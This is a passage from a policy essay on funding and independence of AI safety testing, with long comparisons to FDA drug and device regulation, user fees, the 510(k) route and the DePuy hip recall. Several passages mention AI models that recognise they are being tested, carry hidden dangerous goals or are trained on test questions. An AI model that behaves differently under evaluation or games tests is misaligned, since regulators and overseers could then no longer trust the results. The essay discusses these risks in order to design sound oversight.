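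The argument that regulators demand too much may apply less to AI. Developers know what a delay costs them and have the money to lobby legislators about it, and governments worry about falling behind other countries. Guerreiro and colleagues warn of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to suit themselves, and this could lead a regulator to demand too little testing.

Even a regulator that weighs costs and benefits fairly may demand too much from some firms because it lacks information about them. In Shavell's 1983 model, the regulator cannot see how much harm each firm might do, so it sets one standard to suit the average. Firms with below-average risk then spend too much on care, and those with above-average risk spend too little.

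For example, suppose that nine small developers each have a 1% chance of causing $500 million of harm, and one large developer has a 1% chance of causing $30 billion. The test costs $20 million per developer and is worth $4 million for each small developer and $240 million for the large one. Requiring it of all ten would produce a net gain of $76 million, while requiring it only of the large developer would produce a net gain of $220 million.

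Shavell usually recommends combining regulation with liability. The regulator can then set a lower standard for everyone, because the prospect of paying damages pushes riskier firms to exceed it. This stops working if firms expect to pay for very little of the harm they cause. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) lists four factors that determine which tool is better: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm can pay, whether victims will sue, and administrative costs. For catastrophic AI risks, firms' limited ability to pay and the chance that victims won't sue both favour regulation. Knowledge of the risk would normally favour liability because developers know their own models best, but on an open question they may not know much more than the regulator.

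Open-ended demands can also keep new companies out. An entrant that expects to earn $50 million before testing costs can plan for a $20 million test and keep $30 million. Now suppose there is an even chance that the regulator will ask for another $80 million of research after seeing the result. The entrant would then give up and lose the $20 million it had spent, so its expected gain falls to $5 million. That may not cover the cost of training the model. A large incumbent can absorb such a demand more easily, and might not object to one that keeps smaller rivals out.

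A regulator that had to buy extra tests from its own budget would have a reason to ask whether a third test was worth $20 million, but it might also skip the first test in a year when money was short.

### How much companies test in practice

Developers do have commercial reasons to test. In the first example, a disaster might cost the developer $2 billion in lost customers on top of $1 billion in damages. The $20 million test would then be worth $24 million to the developer, so it would pay for it. Tests also catch faults that would annoy paying users, and a disaster could bring stricter laws. But customers can only punish a developer for harm that they can trace to its model, so concern for reputation is weakest as a reason to test in many of the cases where liability is also weak.

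The clearest public evidence that competition has cut into testing is an April 2025 report in the *Financial Times*. Eight people familiar with the matter said OpenAI had recently given its testers just days to evaluate new models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that GPT-4 had received six months of testing. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cites sources who said the company wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

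Testing can take less time without getting worse, because automated tests can do in a day what once took people weeks. But greater efficiency would not as easily explain why the people involved also described the tests as less thorough and short of resources.

Later evidence points the other way. In October 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months for safety (Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*). He was defending his company's strategy, so he had a reason to pick flattering examples. But four months is a long delay when, according to METR, time horizons double every 3.6 months. OpenAI, the company in the 2025 report, paused some of its work on Astra in August 2026. It has also halted the roll-out of a new model over safety concerns, and the Science Media Centre gathered expert reactions to that decision.

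In November, more than two dozen sources told Mills (2026) that the gap between the power of AI and human control over it was widening dangerously, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reports that staff also accused management of putting the race above safety. Both sides can use this reporting, since the companies had not released the models that worried the employees.

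These accounts suggest that competition shortens testing and that developers will sometimes accept a costly delay when they find a danger themselves. They give much less evidence about dangers that nobody has looked for. Showing that a developer tests less than society would want also requires knowing how much its models might harm outsiders, which is often the open question. There is even less evidence that AI regulators are overcautious, because the US testing framework is only a few months old and officially voluntary.

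## What does drug regulation show about making companies pay?

The United States has split the cost of judging new medicines between drug companies and taxpayers for more than thirty years. A drug's sponsor, the company that develops it and applies to sell it, pays for the trials. Fees from sponsors cover most of the cost of the review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether the drug may go on sale. Taxpayers fund much of the underlying science. This record is good evidence that companies will pay for testing and review when they cannot sell their products without them, but weaker evidence that they will pay for new ways of testing.

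### Who pays for trials, review and science

Trials cost a sponsor much more than review does. Moore, Zhang and Anderson (2018), in *Estimated Costs of Pivotal Trials for Novel Therapeutic Agents*, estimated the costs of the 138 pivotal trials on which the FDA based its approval of 59 drugs in 2015 and 2016. They entered details of each trial, such as the number of patients and visits, into software that contractors use to price such work. The median estimate was $19.0 million, and half of the trials cost between $12.2 million and $33.1 million. The cheapest, at $2.1 million, tested a treatment for a rare metabolic disorder on four patients. The most expensive cost $347 million because its sponsor had to show that a heart-failure drug was no worse than a proven one at preventing deaths and hospital stays.

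The mean cost depended heavily on the question a trial had to answer:

| Feature of the trial | Cheaper design | More expensive design |
|---|---|---|
| What it measured | A stand-in such as a laboratory result: $24.0 million | A clinical outcome such as death: $64.7 million |
| Number of patients | 100 or fewer: $5.9 million | More than 1,000: $77.2 million |
| Length of treatment | 26 weeks or less: $19.7 million | More than 26 weeks: $51.7 million |
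| Comparison | No control group: $13.5 million | Another active drug: $48.9 million |

These figures are estimates from contract prices, not bills, and they leave out failed trials and the cost of making the drug. One of the researchers was also a paid adviser to IQVIA, which makes the software. Still, Moore and colleagues conclude that pivotal trials are usually a modest part of the cost of developing a drug, which other researchers have put at $648 million to $2.8 billion. *From Signal to Certainty* warns that requiring two trials for drugs against chronic obstructive pulmonary disease could nearly double development costs. That is hard to reconcile with these figures, because a second trial with more than 1,000 patients would add about $77 million, or 12% of the $648 million estimate, though it could also delay approval.

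In the year to September 2025, the FDA spent $1.76 billion on its review programme for prescription drugs. User fees, which regulated companies pay to fund a regulator's work, supplied 77% of that, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, an application with clinical data costs $4,600,753, according to *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. That is about a quarter of the median cost of a trial. Companies also owe an annual fee of $416,857 for each approved product subject to it.

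By law, 80% of the fee revenue is meant to come from the annual charges, so companies with drugs already on sale pay for most of the work on new ones. The FDA pools the fees, so a sponsor's money is not set aside for its own review. An extra approval does not directly increase the agency's fee revenue, because a formula sets the total that the fees should raise and the FDA calculates the fee per product from that total.

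The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, pays for much of the earlier science. *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals* covers 86 drugs, each the first to act on a particular biological target. It puts the NIH's average spending before such a drug reached the market at $1.44 billion. The agency spent only about $75 million per approved drug on clinical trials of failed candidates. Most of the $1.44 billion went on biology rather than on ways of testing drugs, so it is only a loose parallel to method research in AI. The similarity is that every company that later aims at the same target can use the results.

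### The 1962 reform moved the burden of proof

A 1938 law required sponsors to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but they could start selling it if the agency did not object within a set period, normally 60 days. Thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe and elsewhere, then caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. It never reached the US market because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking its sponsor for more data. Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required sponsors to get the FDA's approval before selling a new drug and to show that it was effective as well as safe.

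Drug sponsors paid for trials both before and after the 1962 reform, but after it, inconclusive evidence counted against them. Under the old law, a drug went on sale if the FDA did nothing, whereas under the new one it stayed off the market. Sponsors therefore had to spend more to produce enough evidence for approval. The burden of proof can affect how much a company spends even when it does not change who pays.

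The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the new burden did more harm than good. Companies introduced about 40 new chemical entities a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the earlier years to estimate how the number of new drugs depended on the size of the market. Based on that estimate, the number should have stayed roughly the same, so he attributed the fall to the law. He also found little evidence of a benefit. If sponsors had been fooling doctors with useless drugs before 1962, sales of new drugs should have dropped as doctors learned better, but he saw little sign of this. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on their drug spending.

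Critics doubted both parts of the argument. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) questioned the use of sales to judge whether a drug works. A patient who recovers after taking an ineffective drug may well credit the drug, and so may the doctor. The FDA's review of drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 also suggests that the problem was larger than Peltzman thought. By 1984 the agency had found about 1,050 of some 3,400 products not effective, though this count does not show how much patients spent on them.

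Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the fall in new drugs per dollar of research in the United States with the fall in Britain, which did not yet require proof that drugs worked. During the 1960s, the number fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. The British decline must have had other causes, such as easy discoveries running out, which presumably affected the United States too.

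Even allowing for the comparison with Britain, regulation had a substantial effect on the number of new drugs, so the previous section's worry that a regulator may demand too much is more than theoretical. But a count of new drugs gives a cure the same weight as a near-copy of an existing pill, so a 60% fall in the count need not mean a 60% fall in benefit to patients.

### The 1992 reform moved the bill for review

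When Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) in 1992, the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug application, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). PDUFA charged companies fees to pay for reviewers without changing the burden of proof. In return, the FDA made commitments to the companies, such as completing reviews within set times.

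Fees covered 7% of the programme's cost in the first year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). At first, the FDA could spend the money only on work done between receiving an application and deciding on it. Congress later allowed the FDA to spend it also on advice during a drug's development and on safety monitoring after approval.

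To keep fees from replacing public money, the law lets the FDA collect and spend them only if it also spends a minimum amount of public money on review. The minimum for 2025 was $288 million, and the agency spent $399 million. But the minimum is what the FDA spent from public money in 1997, adjusted for inflation, so it doesn't stop the public share from falling as review grows. Companies paid for nearly all of the growth. An AI regulator with the same rule could start out mostly publicly funded and end up mostly funded by fees without anyone deciding to make that change.

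The FDA can waive the application fee for a small business submitting its first drug. It can also waive fees when they would be a significant barrier to innovation or when public health requires it. Drugs for rare diseases are largely exempt from the application fee. In 2025, companies paid no fee for the equivalent of 51 full applications and paid for 68, counting an application without clinical data as half because its fee is half. Rare-disease exceptions accounted for 39 of the 51 and small-business waivers for 10. The small-business waiver saves a start-up $4.6 million, but the start-up must still find $19 million for a typical trial. An AI regulator that copied the waiver would help new companies with the cost of review but not the cost of testing.

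The FDA's authority to collect the fees lapses every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has generally accepted the resulting terms unchanged. The log in FDA's *PDUFA VIII* lists more than 50 meetings with industry representatives between early November 2025 and early January 2026, and three with other stakeholders. Many of the industry meetings were technical sessions on subjects such as factory inspections, so the ratio exaggerates the difference in influence. The difference is still large, and sponsors gained their greater influence along with the obligation to pay the fees.

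The FDA's current authority to charge drug companies these fees expires on 30 September 2027. The agency published its proposed terms for the next five years in August 2026 and must send a final version to Congress by 15 January 2027. The law firm Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026) describes the main changes to the fees. Only companies based in the United States would qualify for the small-business waiver. Sponsors would pay half the application fee if they included data from at least one early-stage trial that began in the United States after 1 October 2027. Neither change has much to do with the cost of review, which suggests that a fee can easily become a tool of industrial policy.

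An FDA official has said that November's midterm elections are unlikely to affect the renewal of user fees, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*. If Congress did let the fees lapse, the FDA would have to rely on its reserves and public funding. At the end of fiscal year 2025, its available fee reserves would have covered about eleven and a half weeks of operations.

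### What the fees bought

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce puts the median approval time today at 12 months for a standard application and 8 months for a priority one, and it credits the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) for the improvement since 1992. Reviews clearly did get faster, but the Chamber, a business lobby, compares an average for 1992 with a median for today, which overstates the improvement if a few very slow reviews pulled up the 1992 average.

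In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated how much sooner drugs reached patients because of PDUFA and used sales data to value the extra time. They estimated that companies gained $7–11 billion and consumers $7–20 billion. At $100,000 per year of life, the total of $14–31 billion is equivalent to 140,000–310,000 life-years. They then estimated the harm from drugs that were submitted during PDUFA's first ten years and later withdrawn for safety reasons. Attributing all of that harm to PDUFA gave an upper limit of 56,000 life-years lost. Subtracting this from the lowest estimate of the benefit still leaves a gain of 84,000 life-years.

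That calculation estimates the benefit by converting from money rather than by counting survivors. It relies on sales to measure what drugs are worth, as Peltzman's study did. The upper limit on harm also leaves out drugs that stayed on the market but proved more dangerous than reviewers had thought. The two figures are far enough apart that PDUFA probably did more good than harm, though I would not put much weight on the exact size of the gap.

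In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) examined whether the deadlines themselves led to safety problems. They found that after 1992 the FDA's approvals bunched up in the weeks just before a deadline. The odds that a company later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline as for drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. Drugs approved just before a deadline were also more likely to receive a severe safety warning later.

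FDA staff replied in the same journal that the study had misclassified some drugs and that the association was not statistically significant once they corrected the data. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected their data too, and maintained that the association held. In 2012 Carpenter and another group of co-authors again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Difficult applications may take longest and carry more risk, which would produce some of this pattern without any rushing. The evidence is a reason to be wary of hard deadlines, but it does not establish how much harm they do.

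The proposed terms for 2028 to 2032 would let the FDA extend a deadline once at its discretion, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). A reviewer who developed doubts late in the review could then have more time, instead of having to approve or reject the drug by the original deadline.

None of these studies isolates the effect of making companies pay. PDUFA brought more staff, deadlines and a new source of money at the same time, and Congress could have used taxes to hire the same reviewers. The companies that paid clearly gained a say in the timetable. An AI regulator could charge fees without promising decisions by a fixed date, but developers would probably ask for that promise, as drug companies did.

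### Somebody has to validate the cheap test

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, such as blood pressure for strokes or tumour size for survival. A trial can measure a surrogate in months when counting deaths would take years. Trials with surrogate endpoints also cost less than half as much on average (see the table of trial costs).

*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) shows that the waiting time also affects which drugs companies study. One cause is the fixed length of patents. A US patent lasts 20 years from the application, and companies usually apply before trials begin. If trials and review take 6 years, the company has 14 years of protected sales, but if they take 16, it has 4. The law restores only some of the lost time. The other cause is short-termism, where companies give too little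 weight to distant profits.

To test this, Budish and colleagues compared the number of clinical trials for each type and stage of cancer with its survival rate. Trials of treatments for early-stage cancer take longer because the patients live longer. Where the five-year survival rate was ten percentage points higher, there were about 9% fewer trials. That alone does not show that anything is wrong, since a long wait hurts society as well as the company.

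Blood cancers offer a more telling comparison, because the FDA has long accepted a surrogate for them based on blood and bone-marrow measurements. Companies ran more trials there than survival rates alone would predict. The researchers used blood cancers as a guide to what would happen if other cancers had accepted surrogates, and estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long waits. The estimate is rough, since blood cancers differ from solid tumours in other ways and are easier for doctors to sample. Still, the comparison is convincing evidence that an accepted surrogate can draw private money into research that companies would otherwise avoid.

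A surrogate is useful only if it reliably predicts the health outcome, and showing that it does takes the kind of long study that companies wanted to avoid. The Framingham Heart Study, which the US government funded, began following 5,209 residents of a Massachusetts town in 1948. It helped to establish high blood pressure and cholesterol as causes of heart disease, and later trials confirmed that lowering them prevents heart attacks and strokes. Companies could then test a blood-pressure drug in months by measuring its effect on blood pressure. A company that paid for such a study in the 1940s would have waited decades for an answer that its competitors could use for free.

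A drug can also improve an unvalidated surrogate while harming patients. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, on the reasonable assumption that fewer irregular beats would mean fewer deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, also government-funded, tested this assumption on patients whose irregular beats the drugs had suppressed. According to its 1991 report, 63 of the 755 patients on either of two of the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo, which means the drugs more than doubled the death rate. The companies that sold the drugs had little reason to pay for a trial that could reveal this.

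A cheap substitute for an uplift trial would need the same kind of check against full trials before an AI reviewer could rely on it.

User fees can cover a little of this work. The law allows the FDA to spend them on research related to drug review. According to Akin Gump, the proposed terms would also have the FDA continue a pilot scheme in which it helps sponsors develop new endpoints for rare diseases. The agency may then present those endpoints in public guidance or at workshops. The sponsor gets early help with its own trial, and other companies learn what the FDA might accept. An AI regulator could likewise offer developers early help in exchange for being able to share the resulting methods publicly.

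### Where the comparison with AI fails

Patents and other exclusive rights keep copies of a drug off the market for years, so the sponsor of a successful drug can earn back the cost of its trials many times over. A developer whose AI model passes a review gets no such protection, and a rival may release a comparable model within months.

This matters less for model testing, because testing an AI model is cheap compared with testing a drug. At the median cost of $41,117 per patient reported by Moore and colleagues, a drug trial with 280 people would cost $11.5 million. Paying the novices in an uplift trial of that size might cost $560,000, plus the cost of the laboratory and staff. A frontier developer can afford that without a patent. Research on methods is harder to fund, and patents do not solve that problem even for drugs, because a patent on a pill lets its owner charge for the pill but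 not for the knowledge that blood pressure predicts strokes.

Drug regulators also had a method available when Congress demanded proof in 1962. Researchers already knew how to assign patients at random to a drug or a placebo and compare the results. The FDA does not always require such trials. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* reports that the share of pivotal trials with random assignment fell from 94% in 1995–1997 to 82% in 2015–2017. But reviewers know what evidence they lose when a trial has no control group, whereas nobody can yet say how much a clean alignment test result is worth when the model may have recognised the test.

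A burden of proof works differently when there is no accepted way to meet it. Under the 1962 rule, a drug company could pay for two good trials and have a fair chance of approval if its drug worked. An AI developer required to prove that its model has no hidden dangerous goals could spend $1 billion on existing tests and still fail to prove it. The regulator would then have to block every advanced model or accept weak evidence. Peltzman measured the cost of a burden that companies could meet, so his figures may understate the cost of a burden that is impossible to meet.

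Drug trials also recruit patients, the kind of people who will bear most of the risk. Many victims of a misused AI model would never have used it, and their losses would depend on what an attacker decided to do. Reviewers can't learn how a determined criminal would behave from a random sample of users. In some areas, AI review is therefore closer to security testing than to drug testing.

The number of payers also differs. The FDA collected annual fees on about 2,800 products in 2025, so few individual payments matter much. If the six companies in September's White House accord paid equal shares of 77% of an AI regulator's budget, each would supply about 13% of the total. A regulator that lost one of them would have to lay off staff or raise the others' fees, so it would have reason to listen to each company even without a threat.

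The largest difference between drugs and AI models may be how quickly they change. A molecule stays the same while its sponsor studies it, so the results of a five-year trial still apply to the drug on sale when the trial ends. AI models change every few months. At the rate METR reports, the length of task the best public models can complete would grow almost fivefold during an 8-month priority review. In a two-year study of whether laboratory stand-ins predict real weapons skill, the model it began with would be replaced before the study ended. The results would still help judge later models, including competitors' models, so slow research in AI is nearly always method research, even when it begins with one company's product.

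## What does device regulation show about the first company to face a question?

Unlike drugs, medical devices change frequently, so the FDA often has to decide how much of the evidence about one device counts for the next. The first company with a new kind of high-risk device has typically waited about seven months longer for approval than the companies that followed. But some of those later companies have sold untested implants on the grounds that they resembled older ones.

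### Three routes to the US market

Congress gave the FDA authority over medical devices in 1976. The agency sorts them into three classes by risk, with toothbrushes in class I, infusion pumps in class II and replacement heart valves in class III. Device companies pay user fees, as drug companies do, but the cost of evidence depends mainly on which of three routes to market a device takes.

Class III devices go through premarket approval. The company must supply "valid scientific evidence", including clinical evidence, that its device is reasonably safe and effective, according to the FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device*. A later company must supply evidence about its own device, so the first company's studies save it little, although it may learn from them what the FDA will accept.

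The 510(k) route is much easier. The company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called a predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. Many applicants need no clinical study. About 99% of the more than 155,000 devices the FDA has let onto the market since 1976 took this route (Aboy, Crespo and Stern, 2024, *Beyond the 510(k)*). The original predicates were devices already on sale in 1976, which Congress allowed to stay on the market, so a chain of comparisons can end at a device that nobody ever paid to test.

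De Novo classification is for new devices of low or moderate risk that have no predicate. The first company supplies the evidence, and the FDA creates a new category. The device then becomes a predicate, so later companies can use the 510(k) route. Aboy and colleagues compare these later companies to makers of generic drugs, except that the first device company, unlike the maker of a new drug, gets no period of exclusive rights based on its clinical data.

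| Route | What the first company pays for | What a follower pays for | FDA's mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | Full evidence, and finding out what the FDA will accept | Full evidence about its own device | 399 days |
| De Novo, then 510(k) | Evidence for the new category | A comparison, plus any tests the category requires | 338 days for the first device |
| 510(k) | Nothing new, because a predicate exists | A comparison, sometimes with clinical data | 150 days |

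Under the De Novo route, later companies sometimes still have to pay for their own testing. To support an app that uses a watch to detect an irregular heartbeat, Apple ran a study with 602 people at five sites. Three cardiologists classified the recordings independently, and Apple compared the app's results with theirs. The FDA then required clinical performance testing for every later app in the category, so followers still had to run tests, though they didn't have to work out what to measure.

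Being first can even be an advantage. Aboy and colleagues warn that a company with an unusually large dataset could persuade the FDA to set a standard that few rivals can meet, or tie the standard to technology it has patented.

### What it costs to go first

The best evidence on the cost of going first comes from *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017), which uses the FDA's records of premarket approvals from 1977 to 2007. The FDA gives each type of device a product code, and Stern counted the first device in each code as the pioneer.

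Pioneers spent 34% longer in the approval process than followers, a difference of 7.2 months. That implies about 21 months for a follower and 28 for a pioneer. Earlier studies of drugs had found the opposite, an advantage for early entrants.

Stern put the cost of the delay at more than 7% of the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. MedWrench's *Two Eminent Reasons to Speed Device Approvals* (2015) gives the calculation, which uses an average development cost of $94 million and assumes that investors could have earned 11.5% a year elsewhere. Tying up $94 million for 7.2 months costs them roughly $6.7 million. The estimate excludes any extra studies that a pioneer has to run because it guessed wrong about what the FDA wanted.

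The $94 million figure comes from *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (Makower and colleagues, 2010), a survey of more than 200 companies. The paper described the FDA's processes as "unpredictable, inefficient, and expensive". Industry groups sponsored it, as MedCity News reported, and they had an interest in a high number. The 34% figure comes from the FDA's own records, so it doesn't have this problem.

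A pioneer might wait longer because reviewers don't understand a new technology, or because they understand it but neither they nor the company know what evidence should count. Stern (2014), in *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, an earlier version of the study, separated these explanations and found that technological novelty was largely unrelated to the time under review. For example, the FDA first approved an implantable defibrillator, which shocks a failing heart back into rhythm, in 1983. From 1998 it gave some modified versions a new product code, and these were still delayed even though reviewers had 15 years of experience with the technology, according to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*.

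Stern looked at nine types of device for which the FDA had published guidance on what applicants should submit and how it would judge the results. The guidance cut approval times for later applicants by 6.1 months, or 41%. The reduction was 6.6 months for drug-eluting stents, which are mesh tubes that hold an artery open and release a drug, but only 2.8 months for heart valves.

These averages probably overstate the effect of guidance alone. The FDA received its first application for a drug-eluting stent in 2002 and published guidance in 2008, after five applications and four approvals. By then its reviewers had six years of practice. The defibrillator evidence suggests that practice with a technology isn't enough, though practice in judging a particular kind of application might be. The data also cover only approved devices, so they leave out companies that gave up while waiting.

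Small companies seem especially reluctant to go first with devices. FDAnews reports that they made up 6.9–17.2% of pioneers in devices, compared with 36.4–54.5% in drugs. A company with one product and enough cash for a year may not survive an extra seven months.

None of this means that the FDA should ask for less evidence. Stern (2013) said that her project made no judgement about how much safety to trade for speed. Her later paper with Kramer and colleagues (2017), *Review Times and Adverse Events for Cardiovascular Devices*, found a correlation, though not a causal link, between shorter reviews of high-risk heart devices and more reports of harm. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, estimated that US testing requirements for devices were about right, since they could not distinguish the existing requirements from the policy with the greatest total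 benefit. If so, the FDA could help pioneers most by telling them sooner what evidence it wants.

### The hip implant that skipped its trial

In July 2008 the FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball turns in a metal cup, although DePuy had not run a clinical study. The implant was in class III, the high-risk class, but a transitional rule from 1976 let some class III devices use the easier 510(k) route until the FDA wrote stricter rules for them. Congress told the agency in 1990 to set a schedule for finishing that work, but at the end of 2012, 19 types of class III device could still use the 510(k) route.

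Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced the implant's predicates, and their predicates in turn, through 95 devices and more than five decades. DePuy had compared the porous surface that bone grows into, the metal-on-metal joint and the unusually large ball with different predicates, none of which had all three features. Some of the predicates with large balls were partial hip replacements, which have no metal cup, so the metal ball moves against the patient's own cartilage.

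For the joint itself, the chain ended at three hip implants from before 1976. Their makers had discontinued them long before 2008 because surgeons had to replace them much more often than other hip implants. The FDA had therefore found the new implant no worse than devices that had already failed. Even a recalled device can serve as a predicate if its maker withdrew it voluntarily.

In 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients with DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant, needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year. More than half a million US patients had received metal-on-metal hips of any brand, according to research reported by RAPS.

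A modest-sized trial could have detected a difference that large. If 13% of one group and 3% of the other needed a second operation, a trial with about 115 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. At the median cost per patient of a drug trial, it would have cost roughly $9.5 million. It would also have taken five years, although the Australian registry's data showed a clear difference within the first year. DePuy saved that money and time, and patients needed further surgery as a result.

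In May 2011 the FDA ordered makers of metal-on-metal hips to study the implants that patients already had, as described in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012). In 2016 the agency began to require premarket approval. No company has obtained this approval for a metal-on-metal total hip replacement, so none is legally on sale in the United States, according to the FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant Systems*.

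It is harder to say how unsafe the 510(k) route is in general. Stern noted that the vast majority of device recalls involved products that had taken it, but this is weak evidence because 99% of devices take it. Studies of predicates are more informative. Everhart and colleagues (2023), cited by Aboy and colleagues, found that companies can choose predicates with questionable safety records, to the detriment of later devices. The average application named 2.6 predicates. *Regulatory approval of new medical devices* reports that devices are often cleared before the first clinical study of them is published. In 2023 the FDA issued draft guidance on how to choose predicates and when to supply clinical data.

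### The first dangerous model, and the ones that resemble it

Before the De Novo route existed, a company that admitted its device was new faced premarket approval, even if the device posed only moderate risk. The high cost of going first gave companies good reason to exaggerate how similar their devices were to existing ones.

AI developers could face the same choice. If a developer's model is the first to give novices real help with a biological weapon, or the first that existing tests cannot clear, that developer may have to design a harder test, pay for it, and argue with reviewers about what the result means. The pioneers Stern studied could expect some time alone on the market. According to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, the delay used up 16–21% of that time, which implies about three to four years in total. An AI developer's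 lead may last only months. At the rate METR reports, time horizons would quadruple in 7.2 months, so a delay that long could use up the whole lead. The developer would be tempted to say that its model resembled one already on the market.

Developers already use resemblance as evidence. Anthropic cited experience with earlier models as one of four lines of evidence in its August argument about misalignment. Resemblance is reasonable to consider alongside other evidence, but it would be a poor reason to skip the tests.

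Medical software shows how a formal rule of similarity could go wrong. Aboy and colleagues explain that the FDA's comparison focuses on hardware, so a device with an entirely new algorithm can pass as equivalent to an old one. For example, the agency cleared a digital cough detector as equivalent to a medical tape recorder. In a language model, nearly everything that matters for safety is in the software. Two models could have the same purpose and general design even though only one could break into a power grid.

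Small changes between models can also add up to a large one. If a developer compared each month's model with the previous month's, METR's trend implies that the time horizon would grow by about 21% each month. No single comparison would look alarming, but after a year the horizon would be about ten times as long. A developer could also copy DePuy's approach by citing one model for its safeguards, another for its hacking ability and a third for its access to tools, even though nobody had tested the combination.

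### What an AI regulator could publish

After the first review of a new danger, a regulator could publish the method and still require every developer to apply it. For an uplift trial, the published method would specify the general design of the tasks, the number of participants, whether testers must remove the safeguards, and what result would block a release. The second developer would not have to pay for research into the method, but would still pay to test its own model, much as the companies that followed Apple did. Publication would not repay the first developer.

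The regulator could also explain why it accepted the evidence. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, the agency has published summaries for devices classified through this route since 2010. Later companies can use them to see what kind of information they will need.

Repeating a full trial for every minor update would be wasteful, so some comparison with earlier models seems unavoidable. The hip case suggests how to limit it. A developer should have to compare its model with a single predecessor that itself went through the full tests and that its maker had not withdrawn for safety reasons. Permission to rely on a comparison could lapse once capability had grown by a set amount. If that amount were a doubling of the time horizon, new full tests would be needed about every 3.6 months on the current trend.

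Stent makers waited six years for guidance, which is longer than AI developers could wait. But guidance can also come too early. By 2008 the FDA knew about blood clots in patients with drug-eluting stents, which Cardiac Interventions Today (2008) cited as a reason to keep monitoring devices after approval. Guidance written in 2002 might have missed this risk. An AI regulator could publish provisional criteria within weeks and set a date to revise them. It could also talk to developers before they design their tests, as Stern recommended for devices. Outside scientists should probably check the criteria, since the first developer will know most about the test and could favour a version that only it can afford.

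### Where the comparison with devices fails

Unlike a heart valve, an AI model can be trained on the questions used to test it. A regulator would have to publish the design of a test but keep the questions secret. For tests about biological weapons, some of the design would also be too dangerous to publish.

Joint registries worked because surgeons could record which implant each patient had and whether it needed replacing. Nobody keeps such a record for AI, and harm is often hard to trace to a model. A mistaken clearance could therefore go unnoticed for much longer than the two years it took to expose the ASR XL.

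The most important difference between device review and AI review is the kind of uncertainty involved. Stern found that guidance helped when reviewers largely understood the technology but had not yet settled what applicants should submit. Some AI questions are of this kind, such as how many participants an uplift trial needs. For others, such as whether a model has hidden goals, nobody yet has a method that guidance could describe. If a regulator published a checklist anyway, developers could complete it and win clearance on evidence as weak as DePuy's.

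## If developers pay, can the evaluator stay independent?

A developer can pay for an evaluation without controlling it, but only if other people choose the evaluator, decide what it examines and publish what it finds. The worst conflicts arise when one company holds several of these powers. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where pollution auditors reported far more truthfully when factories could not choose or pay them.

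### Paying, choosing, setting the scope and publishing

A drug company pays the FDA a fee but cannot seek US approval from another regulator, so the fee gives it little influence over any one decision. Anthropic paid nothing for METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 but still had ways to influence it, because it granted the access and could edit the summary before METR signed off.

Developer payment threatens an evaluator's independence when the developer also chooses the evaluator. Suppose an evaluator earns $3 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five years. A harsh report then puts $15 million of revenue at risk. The evaluator would not face this risk if someone other than the developer assigned the work at a fixed fee.

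A developer that sets the scope can limit what an evaluation finds without threatening the evaluator. It can hire a scrupulous evaluator to test for hacking ability but leave hidden goals out of the contract.

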